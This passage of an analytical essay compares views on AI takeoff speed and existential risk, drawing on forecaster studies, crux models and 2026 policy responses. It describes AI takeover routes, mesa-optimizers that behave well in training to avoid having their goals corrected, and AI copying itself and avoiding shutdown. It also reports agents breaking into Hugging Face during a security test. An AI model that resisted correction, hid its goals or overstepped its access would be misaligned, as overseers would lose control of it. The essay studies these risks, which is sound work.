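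But Christiano's agreements cast doubt on both steps. He predicts in agreement 2 that there probably won't be a strong consensus about catastrophic risk until AI poses a meaningful existential risk each year. He adds in agreement 6 that even people who think about accidents tend to turn to risks that seem more realistic and less like science fiction, which are much less likely to be existential. Even a consensus might not lead to anything useful, according to agreement 3. So a slow takeoff improves the chances of a good response, but how much depends on how well institutions already work.

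### What forecasters said about policy

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 11 concerned and 11 sceptical forecasters to look for cruxes together over eight weeks in spring 2023. They estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined such a catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

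Six of the concerned forecasters lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them cited policy responses. Those three went from 60% to 30%, from 25% to 20%, and from 21% to 18%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public paid to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. The three account for 38 of the 55 percentage points by which the group's estimates fell in total. But the forecaster who went from 60% to 30% accounts for 30 of those 38 points, and said that such developments were only part of the reason.

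That forecaster thought it had become more likely that people would coordinate to slow or stop AI research. The forecaster who ended at 18% hadn't included regulation in the original estimate, and now thought that at least the EU and the US would probably adopt rules that meaningfully reduced the risk. Neither cited evidence that AI would advance more slowly on its own. One sceptic also lowered an estimate, partly because regulation seemed likely to hold the technology back.

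Rosenberg and colleagues list society's response among four main drivers of the disagreement. The others are how long AI will take to far surpass humans, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, and whether killing everyone will remain difficult. Only the first of these three is close to takeoff speed, and it is about when AI reaches that level as well as how fast.

The sceptics argued that governments are usually effective at regulation and that society adjusts when a technology starts to cause harm. One, who compared people to an immune system, said he wouldn't necessarily raise his estimate of the risk if an AI did something bad by 2030, because people would react. He also described a paradox in which safety researchers' worry makes him less worried, since they are likely to make progress, while his own lack of worry may give them more reason to be concerned.

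The concerned forecasters replied that the world has handled nuclear weapons and climate change badly, and that regulation usually comes years after the first problems. One also argued that countries would find it harder to coordinate if they expected AI to have a very large economic impact, because access to the best models could become a strategic advantage. This is a serious objection to the idea that a slow takeoff helps, because the profitable years before AI becomes dangerous would bring warnings but also give companies and states more reasons to continue developing it.

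Forecasters in the study also estimated the risk with and without the US government adopting at least five of twelve ideas for AI policy by the end of 2030. The median concerned forecaster would put the risk at 18% with adoption and about 28% without it, while the median sceptic would put it at 0.10% and 0.14%. Regulation therefore matters a lot to many concerned people's own estimates, but adopting it would still leave the two medians about 18 percentage points apart.

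The forecasters were much less sure what a disaster would do. They considered a scenario in which AI causes two disasters by 2030. The first kills at least 10,000 people or does $1 billion of damage, and the second, within three years, is at least ten times as bad. The concerned forecasters' median estimate of existential risk after such events was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour on a slightly clarified version. The 17% was lower than their estimate if the events didn't happen. Individual answers to the clarified version ranged from 6% to 90%. A disaster would show that AI is dangerous but could also make people act, and these forecasters disagreed widely about which effect would be larger.

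Some evidence suggests that policy is not the main difference between the two groups. When the researchers asked participants at the end for their biggest disagreement with the other side, no concerned forecaster named policy, though some sceptics named society's response. Concerned forecasters also often predicted that particular policies would hardly change their estimates, although three changed theirs because policymakers started paying attention. The group was small, and its members may not predict their own future opinions reliably.

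### Responses to AI risk in 2026

By 2026, society had real AI incidents to respond to. That July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

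The US government has relied on voluntary commitments. In September, President Trump and AI companies signed a set of them called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may hire auditors before the standards are ready.

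The international response has been narrower. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The agreement contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

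Anthropic has gone further by itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its head, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Its forecasters' median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, at most about 7% of six weeks. The effect may be this small partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

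| Response | How a pessimist might read it | How a moderate might read it |
|---|---|---|
| California's lawsuit | Courts act after the damage, and nobody can sue after a fatal first critical try. | Companies now have a financial reason to prevent smaller failures, which are the ones they can learn from. |
| White House Accord | The companies volunteered, and nothing obliges them to stop if an audit goes badly. | Outside auditors can find problems that a company misses or would rather ignore, and voluntary standards can become law. |
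| Paris Call | An agreement without the US or China cannot restrain the race between them. | Sharing alerts lets one developer learn from another's failure, even without a treaty. |
| Anthropic's delay | Even a company that wants to slow down gains only a few days by doing it alone. | A leading developer gave up time without a disaster forcing it to, and the same step would achieve more if others joined. |

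The pessimist's reading fits these measures better if the standard is whether they would prevent a catastrophe. None of the four requires companies in general to stop training a dangerous model. The concerned forecasters' answers from 2023 also support this reading. A law requiring companies to test AI before releasing it would not have changed the median participant's estimate, and the Accord's audits are only voluntary. An enforced international pause of at least six months would have lowered the concerned group's median to 9%, but Anthropic's delay is much shorter and doesn't bind other companies.

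The moderate's reading is stronger on whether society reacts to warnings at all. California sued within about four months of the break-in, and the federal government and leading companies agreed on audits within five. The timing doesn't prove that the break-ins caused the Accord, and Amodei's decision had no single trigger. Still, people have begun to act before AI has caused deaths on a large scale, which is earlier than some of the concerned forecasters feared.

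These responses came before any economic takeoff, but they depended on systems failing visibly while people could still contain them. Kulveit expects such failures if AI capabilities improve gradually. Expectations about society's response therefore probably depend more on whether capabilities jump than on how fast economic output grows.

Speed still determines whether a response comes in time. In a takeoff lasting ten years, five months from a break-in to a deadline for hiring auditors would be quick. At the pace Christiano thinks possible once AI research is fully automated, developers would have replaced their systems before the auditors started work on them.

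## Mapping the disagreements as a connected model

A map of cruxes, unlike a list, shows which other answers someone should reconsider if they change their mind about one. Each crux is a node, and an arrow leads from one node to another if the answer to the first affects the answer to the second. The last arrows lead to the outcomes people are worried about, so a reader who disagrees with one answer can follow the arrows to the conclusions that depend on it.

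### Cottier and Shah's diagram

Cottier and Shah (2019), in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, mapped 15 disputed questions and drew arrows between related ones. Three are about takeoff: whether AI's abilities will jump on the way to human level, whether they will jump afterwards, and whether AI will speed up its own progress by improving itself. The others include whether today's machine learning methods can reach human level at all. The arrows represent evidence rather than strict logic, so a "yes" to one question only makes a "yes" to the next more or less plausible.

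Takeoff matters in the diagram mainly because a jump leaves fewer chances to build systems, see what goes wrong and fix it. Cottier and Shah thought takeoff had probably attracted more debate than any other question. They also thought support for a jump had fallen a lot in the few years before 2019, largely because of writing by Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace. But the question they call a strong crux is whether the first human-level AI will behave like a single agent pursuing goals. People who expect this tend to see alignment as a problem where a single mistake is fatal. So the most debated question may not be the one that most affects people's conclusions.

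The diagram also has a node for a "creeping failure", which can happen without a jump. Each small increase in AI's role causes some problems but is profitable enough to go ahead anyway, until society depends on a complex system that can collapse or drift away from what people value.

In *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, Cottier and Shah covered only technical questions. A reader suggested adding whether AI researchers will be careful by default, and one of the two agreed that this seemed to be a real crux. Missing arrows in their diagram are also hard to interpret. According to the same reply thread, one arrow was left out because it was too weak to justify the extra clutter. In 2021 another reader began rebuilding the diagram in software that could handle probabilities, and was surprised to find no arrow from having many useful AI tools to being able to correct course.

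### The larger model

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project expanded the diagram into a much larger model. Daniel Eth of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, David Manheim, and Aryeh Englander of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory led the project. The laboratory paid for the first year. Cottier joined the team, which published a series of posts starting in August 2021 and a summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, in June 2022.

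The team used Analytica, a decision-modeling program in which a node can contain a smaller map, called a module.

| Module | Main questions |
|---|---|
| Analogies and prior beliefs | How hard is it to improve intelligence around human level, and does it get much harder beyond that? |
| Paths to human-level AI | What kind of AI will get there, and when? |
| Takeoff | Will there be a jump or an intelligence explosion, how fast will the economy grow, and how many systems will share power? |
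| Learned optimization | Will training produce AI with goals of its own? |
| Safety research | Will alignment methods work, and will they be ready in time? |
| Failure modes | Does one AI or group take over, or do people lose control gradually? |

An arrow in the model means that one answer is evidence about another, but not necessarily its cause. For instance, human-level AI being only a few years away would suggest that few breakthroughs remain, but the date doesn't cause the number of breakthroughs.

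The arrows also never form a loop, which simplifies the calculations. But takeoff speed and governments' response can each affect the other, and to include both effects, the team would have to split these nodes into several time periods.

The analogies module combines evidence from human evolution, human history, the brain, machine learning and the longer history of AI. The model separates whether each claim is true from how informative it is about AI. It then combines the evidence with a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the pieces as independent once the true answer is given. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that improving intelligence is easy, then accepts five claims that are each twice as likely to be true if it is easy than if it isn't. The odds go from 1:1 to 32:1, or about 97%. The classifier would give the same result if all five claims came from a single intuition, in which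 case 97% would be far too high.

### From evolution to catastrophe through takeoff

One complete route through the model starts with a belief about human evolution and ends with an AI takeover:

1. Someone believes that human ancestors became intelligent unusually fast, although natural selection did not favour intelligence much more strongly than before. This is evidence that improving intelligence is easy around human level.
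2. If it is easy, human-level AI probably needs few further breakthroughs. The team tentatively defines "few" as at most two new paradigms on the scale of deep learning and nine smaller advances.
3. If software is the last thing missing, each of those breakthroughs is a large part of the problem, so the final one makes AI's abilities jump.
4. After a jump, people have less time to notice and correct bad behaviour. If the AI also resists correction, and nobody managed to align it in advance, they are left with a misaligned AI.
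5. The developer that made the jump has no equals for a while. Unless governments, laws or other AI systems prevent it, its AI can gain a "decisive strategic advantage", which is enough power to overcome any opposition.
6. If the AI tends to seek influence, it uses that advantage, and the model counts the result as an existential catastrophe.

A fast takeoff affects this route in two ways, by making misalignment harder to correct and by concentrating power. But several steps in the route don't follow from speed. Someone could be certain that AI capabilities will jump and still think catastrophe unlikely, because they expect that the AI will accept correction or that alignment research will succeed before the jump.

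*Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence* describes a way to calculate one version of step 5, in which an AI project simply outgrows the rest of the world. If the project starts with a share *s* of world output and the rest of the economy barely grows in the meantime, the number of times it has to double to reach half of the total is:

doublings = log₂((1 − *s*) / *s*)

A project that starts with 0.1% of world output needs about ten doublings to reach half. That takes ten years if it doubles every year, but only ten months if it doubles every month. With a one-year lead over its rivals, it would succeed only in the faster case. The team treats half of world output as the most an AI project could need to take control, since people have taken control of countries through political manipulation without first owning most of the economy.

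### A route that doesn't go through takeoff

Another route starts from the belief that human-level AI will come from methods like today's deep learning. Training these systems means searching through a vast number of possible programs for one that scores well. *Modeling Risks From Learned Optimization* covers the possibility that this program will be a "mesa-optimizer", meaning that it will itself search for ways to achieve a goal. Its goal may match the developers' goal only in training. In the post's example, developers want an AI that finds the shortest way out of any maze, but every door in the training mazes is red, including the exit. The AI learns to look for the next red door. It can still navigate other mazes well, but it heads for red doors instead of the exit.

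A more capable AI might realise that it is in training and resist correction by behaving well so that nobody changes its goal. Its developers might then fail to see the danger, or see it and fail to coordinate to stop the AI's release. The model's next node is misaligned AI, which follows unless other research has already produced a reliable way to align AI. None of the nodes so far is about takeoff.

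No single AI has to take over after that. Many misaligned systems could spread through the economy until people can't manage without them, and then take power together. The team calls this a correlated automation failure, one of three outcomes in which people lose control without anyone gaining a decisive advantage:

| Outcome | What happens | Requires misaligned AI? | Requires society to depend on AI? |
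|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-rolling catastrophe | AI systems pursue imperfect stand-ins for what people want, until civilisation can't recover | Yes | Probably |
| Correlated automation failure | Influence-seeking AI systems together take power from people | Yes | Probably |
| Extreme Moloch | People use AI to compete so fiercely that they destroy most of what they value | No | No |

"Moloch" comes from the title of an essay about destructive competition. That outcome could happen even if developers solved alignment completely.

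Takeoff can still change how likely this route is, because arrows lead from the takeoff module to some of its nodes. A fast takeoff leaves less time to correct course, and the team expects faster growth to make society more dependent on AI. Both effects make the first two outcomes in the table more likely. But faster growth also makes it more likely that one project gains a decisive advantage, which would rule out all three. For Extreme Moloch, this is the only effect of takeoff that the team describes, so a faster takeoff makes that catastrophe less likely and a takeover by one project more likely. The arrows don't show whether the total risk goes up.

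### What feeds both takeoff and alignment

The kind of AI that first reaches human level affects both takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. According to *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, it influences how many breakthroughs remain, whether the last one suddenly makes everything else work, and whether training can produce a mesa-optimizer. For example, a computer emulation of a human brain could arrive suddenly, but it wouldn't be found through training, so that source of misalignment would be absent. The paper also suggests that early emulations might be better at advancing safety research than at advancing AI's abilities. A person who expects emulations to come first could therefore expect a sudden takeoff and still be fairly optimistic about alignment.

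The date of human-level AI has more consistent effects. An early date suggests that few breakthroughs remain, which makes a jump more likely, and it gives alignment researchers less time. Someone who expects human-level AI soon therefore has reason to expect both a fast takeoff and unsolved alignment, even if they see no connection between the two.

Human evolution also appears in both parts of the model. In the analogies module, it is evidence about how easily intelligence improves. In the module on learned optimization, it is evidence about goals, because natural selection produced people who pursue things other than reproduction. People who trust comparisons with evolution will probably accept both arguments, while those who distrust them, as Pope does, may reject both.

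### The missing probabilities

The team planned to ask experts for a probability at each node and then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for the uncertain answers and counts how often each outcome occurs. Users could have replaced the experts' numbers with their own. But *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the post about this stage, gives no probabilities and describes mostly preparatory work.

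The team worried that experts might answer different questions. If two researchers mean different things by "mesa-optimizer", averaging their probabilities that one will emerge makes little sense. So the team first wanted experts to sort cards with AI terms into groups and explain their choices. It had tested its methods internally but not yet with outside experts, and it hadn't worked out how to summarise the results. In a comment from about the same time, Englander wrote that the project had not yet reached formal elicitation or much of the quantitative work. The abstract of the 2022 report describes software that can incorporate probabilities but mentions no results from experts.

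*Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a later thesis, says the project collected estimates in structured expert interviews and tested which of them most affected the conclusions. The team's own posts don't support this, and they are better evidence of what the team had done by then.

The model has other gaps. It treats outcomes as more clear-cut than the team thinks they are, leaves out recovery from a temporary loss of control, and has no scenario in which some AI systems are aligned and others aren't. The team says the economic part needs more detail on regulation and slow political processes. The model also leaves out the possibility that humanity agrees never to build human-level AI, which makes it a poor tool for examining Yudkowsky's call for a shutdown.

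The lack of numbers matters most for the question of how much of the disagreement comes from takeoff speed, because the same model is compatible with takeoff speed being a major crux or a trivial one. Two people could accept every arrow in the model, yet one might put the risk of catastrophe at 60% in a fast takeoff and 10% in a slow one, while the other puts it at 60% and 55%. If both raise their probability of a fast takeoff from 20% to 80%, the first person's total risk goes from 20% to 50%, but the second person's only goes from 56% to 59%.

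### Later models with numbers

The methods for a quantitative version existed before the project began. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses a fault tree, a method engineers also use to study nuclear accidents, to show how self-improving AI could lead to catastrophe. Analysts start with the disaster and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. With a probability for each failure, they can calculate the probability of the disaster. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that studies of AI catastrophe still typically deal with uncertainty by discussing it or exploring several scenarios, without an explicit probability model.

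The project's most direct successor, Meyer's *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), uses language models to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks, which are maps with a table of probabilities at each node. Meyer estimates that formalising one argument by hand took 200 to 400 hours of expert work, and reports that the automated system takes minutes. He calls the system's extraction imperfect and its validation preliminary.

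Meyer's main demonstration uses the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument, in which the total risk is the product of the probabilities of six premises. None of the premises, as Meyer lists them, is about takeoff speed, so changing their probabilities wouldn't directly show how much speed matters. Such models also need checking, because the thesis gives the total risk as about 5%, but the six probabilities it lists multiply to about 6.4%.

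Other quantitative work has different aims. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* describes a method that multiplies how often someone attempts a harmful sequence of events by how likely it is to succeed and how much damage it would do. Its running example is cybercrime, where analysts can start from attacks that already happen. *Dynamical models of AI governability*, from the research group EleutherAI, is closer to the subject because it presents a model that predicts how AI development might turn out. EleutherAI calls the model a proof of concept for part of an early-warning system and says it hasn't built the whole system.

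The best-developed numbers on takeoff come from models that don't estimate the risk of catastrophe. Davidson's simulation estimates how long takeoff will last, and the AI Futures Project estimates how Anthropic's training delay affects when dangerous capabilities arrive. Neither of these models, nor Meyer's demonstration, gives a figure for how sensitive the risk is to takeoff speed.

Davidson's results could supply the probabilities for the takeoff part of a map. Someone would still have to estimate how much more likely people are to catch and correct a misaligned AI in a ten-year takeoff than in a ten-month one. That depends on how much of what people learn from weaker systems still applies to stronger ones, which is what Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about.

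## Forecasters on both sides searching for cruxes

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 forecasters, some concerned about AI risk and others sceptical, how particular events would change their estimates of the risk. Their answers provided some of the kind of numbers that the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project never got. The study used adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change each person's view. Rosenberg and colleagues published the results in March 2024, and a journal version appeared in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

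### Who took part and how far they moved

The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, came from the institute's 2022 tournament, where they had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their forecasts well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the risk above 10%. It found them mainly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Because the institute picked people for their disagreement, the gap between the groups doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

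The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's view and then look for cruxes. The sceptics also read essays arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere.

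| Risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001–2% | 2.4–55% |

The highest final estimate was 55%, so hardly anyone in the study was a pessimist. Most of the concerned participants were moderates, and the results are about how moderates differ from sceptics.

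Few participants changed their minds because of the arguments themselves. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited policy, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and one decided that an AI takeover was more likely than a catastrophe as the study defined it. That definition required extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so an AI that seized power but left ten million people alive in a working economy would not count.

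A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected to this focus on extinction, calling it perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. The definition explains only part of the gap. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the two sides' medians were 32% and 1%.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement either. In a final survey, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched the arguments the other side had given for its own view. Both groups knew that sceptics stress how hard it is to kill everyone, and that concerned people stress how hard alignment is.

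### How the study scored a crux

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned the most promising into 33 questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each and four questions for forecasts of about an hour. Some of the four repeated quick questions. For each question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and their estimate of the risk if it did. The institute calculated what their risk estimate would have to be if the event didn't happen.

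Value of information measures how much a person expects to change their estimate on learning the answer. It is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here measures how much better someone's forecasts would score, on average, if they moved from an old estimate *p* to a new estimate *q* and *q* was right:

KL(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

If C is the possible crux and U is the catastrophe, then:

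value of information = P(C) × KL(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U if not C), P(U))

In the study's example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down, and her estimate would rise to 28% if it did. To be consistent, she must then go down to 15.7% if it doesn't, because 35% of 28% plus 65% of 15.7% is 20%. With logarithms to base 10, the two divergences are 0.0080 and 0.0027, and the value of information is:

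0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 ≈ 0.0045

This number is hard to interpret by itself, so the institute compares it with the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For Alice, that would be worth 0.217, so her question is worth about 2.1% of the maximum, which was a high score by the study's standards.

The logarithms make a change from 0.1% to 0.2% count for more than it would in percentage points. The institute wanted this because many of the sceptics' changes were tiny in absolute terms. The score also depends on how likely an event is, so an alarming event scores low if nobody expects it. The median sceptic would raise their forecast to 1.3% after two escalating AI disasters, but gave those disasters only a 0.25% chance.

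Value of discrimination measures how much a question should narrow the gap between two people. The distance between their estimates *a* and *b* is KL(*a*, *b*) + KL(*b*, *a*), and the value of discrimination is:

distance now − [*m* × distance if C + (1 − *m*) × distance if not C]

Here *m* is a compromise between the two people's probabilities of C, calculated from the geometric mean of their odds. A positive result means the institute expects the answer to reduce their disagreement, and a negative one means it expects the answer to increase it.

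### The best shared crux

The question that did most to narrow the disagreement between the groups was whether, by the end of 2030, the evaluation organisation METR or a similar project would conclude that leading AI models can acquire resources, plan how to copy themselves, and avoid being switched off outside a controlled setting. One of the two versions of this question was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The next most successful question was the best crux for only seven pairs.

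Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with the middle pair, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

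The compromise probability is about 22%, and the formula gives an expected reduction of 5.35%. That would shrink the 22.7-point gap to 21.48 points, the published figure. (Weighting the gaps in percentage points directly would leave about 21.7.) Most of the disagreement would therefore remain after the study's best shared crux was resolved.

If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, Blake's estimate would barely change and Yael's would move further from it. The gap narrows only if evaluators find nothing and Yael becomes less worried. But Yael can't expect to become less worried on average, because her own probabilities imply that her future estimate will average 22.9%, the same as it is now. The expected narrowing comes from using 22% as the chance of a finding instead of her 31.5%. The 22% gives some weight to the sceptics' view that nothing alarming will happen.

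No single question could have done much better for most sceptics. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever raising their estimate above 1%. The institute also points out that if one question could settle most of a large disagreement, the two people probably wouldn't disagree so much.

The two groups mostly cared about different questions, apart from the one about dangerous abilities. The scores below are medians, as a percentage of the maximum value of information.

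| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Evaluators find the three dangerous abilities | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
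| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |

Each group would learn most from people like themselves changing their minds. If at least three of the five alignment researchers, who include Christiano and Soares, halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, but most sceptics would not change theirs. The question of whether the researchers would do this was the most likely to widen the gap between the groups' estimates. Both groups expect the researchers not to become less worried, which would make the concerned slightly more worried and leave the sceptics' estimates unchanged. Christiano has since become more worried.

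Rankings based on 11 people per group are fragile. Many of the questions have statistically indistinguishable scores, and the Forecasting Research Institute dropped 13 answers because the probabilities contradicted each other. According to the notes to the institute's *adversarial-collab* data, participants also revised their overall estimates during the project, so the same person may start from a different estimate on different questions. The medians are therefore better for comparing large effects with small ones than for ranking similar scores.

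### Growth, efficiency and self-improvement

Four of the institute's questions came close to one of the meanings of takeoff, though it did not ask how long takeoff would last. Two were about economic growth, in the world by 2070 and in the US by 2030. The third, about a capability discontinuity, was whether the computing power needed for a top result on a leading benchmark would fall a hundredfold within a month. The fourth, about the start of an intelligence explosion, was whether an AI would write and deploy better AI-writing software without anyone asking it to.

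| | World output grows more than 15% in a year by 2070 | US growth averages at least 4% from 2023 to 2030 | Hundredfold efficiency gain in a month by 2030 | AI writes and deploys better AI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, concerned | 43% | 25% | 15% | 10% |
| Chance, sceptics | 2% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Risk with and without it, concerned | 26% / 19.75% | 25% / 25% | 32% / 23.06% | 30% / 20.71% |
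| Risk with and without it, sceptics | 0.50% / 0.10% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 0.30% / 0.10% | 0.21% / 0.10% |
| Share of maximum information, concerned | 8.93% | 0% | 0.06% | 0.40% |
| Share of maximum information, sceptics | 0.02% | 0% | 0.00% | 0.03% |
| Expected change in the gap | 5.34% wider | 0.09% narrower | 1.43% narrower | 1.58% narrower |

The question about world growth by 2070 was the most informative in the study for the concerned group, but almost uninformative for the sceptics. The groups' estimates of how likely that growth was did not overlap, with the lowest among the concerned at 15% and the highest among the sceptics at 11.2%. But the median sceptic would put the risk at only 0.5% even if the growth came, so persuading sceptics to expect it would not turn them into moderates.

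Rosenberg and colleagues class this question as one of the strongest divergent cruxes, meaning they expect the answer to drive the two sides further apart. Five of the concerned participants thought such growth would raise the risk and six thought it would lower it. Among the sceptics, five thought it would raise the risk, two thought it would lower it, and four saw no effect. The medians in the table hide this split, and the medians for "with" and "without" can come from different people. That may be why they seem to suggest the opposite, that growth would make the concerned more worried and its absence would reassure them and narrow the gap.

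Participants who found growth reassuring took it as evidence of control. One concerned participant, called Xander in the study, reasoned that a year of such growth would almost certainly mean that superintelligence existed and hadn't killed everyone that year. Others thought that AI powerful enough to transform the economy would also be powerful enough to be dangerous. The question's wording favours the reassuring interpretation, because it excludes anything produced by AI that humans don't control, including an economic boom after an AI takeover.

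The split also explains how learning the answer to the question can increase disagreement. Suppose a concerned person puts the risk at 25% and the chance of growth at 43%. If growth would lower their risk estimate to 15%, its absence would have to raise the estimate to about 33%. Suppose a sceptic gives growth a 2% chance and puts the risk at 0.1% either way. The compromise probability of growth is then about 11%, so the formula gives most weight to the outcome without growth, and the expected gap widens from about 25 points to about 30. If growth would instead raise the concerned person's estimate to 35%, the expected gap would narrow to about 19 points.

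Large shifts in opposite directions also explain the high information score. For a person who held exactly the concerned group's median answers, this question would score only about 0.5% of the maximum, far below the group's median score of 8.93%. Individual participants thought growth was very informative, but they disagreed about which way it should move their forecasts.

The question is about whether an economic takeoff will happen, not how fast it will be. Growth of 15% in one year is less than a four-year doubling requires, so a "yes" is compatible with both a slow and a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. Yudkowsky, who expected humanity to die before growth picked up, could answer "no" for a very different reason than a sceptic would.

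US growth of 4% had no value as a crux for the median member of either group, and more than half of each group did not think it was relevant to AI risk. Many saw no clear connection between the two, and many did not think 4% growth would be a very surprising change from past trends. One participant cited the internet boom of the late 1990s as a precedent. This supports Kokotajlo's doubts about using output to track danger, at least for modest growth in one country.

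Sudden technical progress worked better as a shared crux. Nearly everyone agreed that a hundredfold efficiency gain in a month would be a bad sign, because it would probably mean that AI had found ways to improve itself. But few people expected it, and it would raise the concerned participants' median estimate by only about nine percentage points. A theoretical solution to alignment would reduce that median from about 24% to 2%. Their estimates therefore depended much more on whether anyone solves alignment than on any of these measures of speed.

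### What lies behind the gap

Of the study's four drivers of disagreement, the closest to takeoff speed is how long AI will take to become far more capable than humans in every relevant domain. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work. But when asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic 2450.

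A sceptic who gave both median answers would expect an extremely slow takeoff, with more than three centuries between powerful AI and the loss of human dominance. The sceptics explained that some important tasks would still need humans, that robots would lag behind software, and that AI might run out of useful training data. They also thought societies might choose not to use powerful AI widely. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% for the median concerned forecaster.

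The 405-year difference reflects more than expected speed, though. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". The commenter who objected to the focus on extinction also asked whether humans would count as displaced if they chose to follow AI advisers that really represented their interests, or if they gradually turned themselves into AIs. Answers to the question therefore depend both on what forecasters expect AI to be able to do and on what they expect people to let it do.

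Some of the concerned participants did mention gradual progress when they listed the sceptics' best arguments. One wrote that dangers would be apparent before they became critical. Another wrote that superintelligence wouldn't take people completely by surprise, which would leave time for trial and error. A third argued that if progress is continuous, no AI will be much smarter than all the others, and a large community of AI systems might have reasons to preserve the existing order. All three arguments are versions of the simple takeoff explanation, and none of the scored questions tested them directly.

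The second driver is how often AI systems will develop goals that lead to human extinction. The sceptics thought that such goals were possible but were a small part of the very large range of possible goals, and that AI trained on human data would probably absorb human values. The concerned forecasters replied with arguments about power-seeking and generalization much like Soares's. This dispute doesn't depend on how long takeoff lasts. The remaining drivers are how hard it is to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

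Rosenberg and colleagues also suspect that some of the gap has little to do with AI. The sceptics trusted past rates of change and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. A concerned participant observed that sceptics get a low probability of extinction by multiplying the probabilities of everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people get a low probability of survival by doing the same with everything that must go right.

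### A thousand years instead of eighty

The disagreement looked much smaller when the institute asked about a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes. These included extinction through AI, the loss of half the population, and people's average rating of their own lives falling below four out of ten. The table gives the median probability that at least one of these outcomes happens.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
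|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' rows add up to more than their total because each figure is a separate median.)

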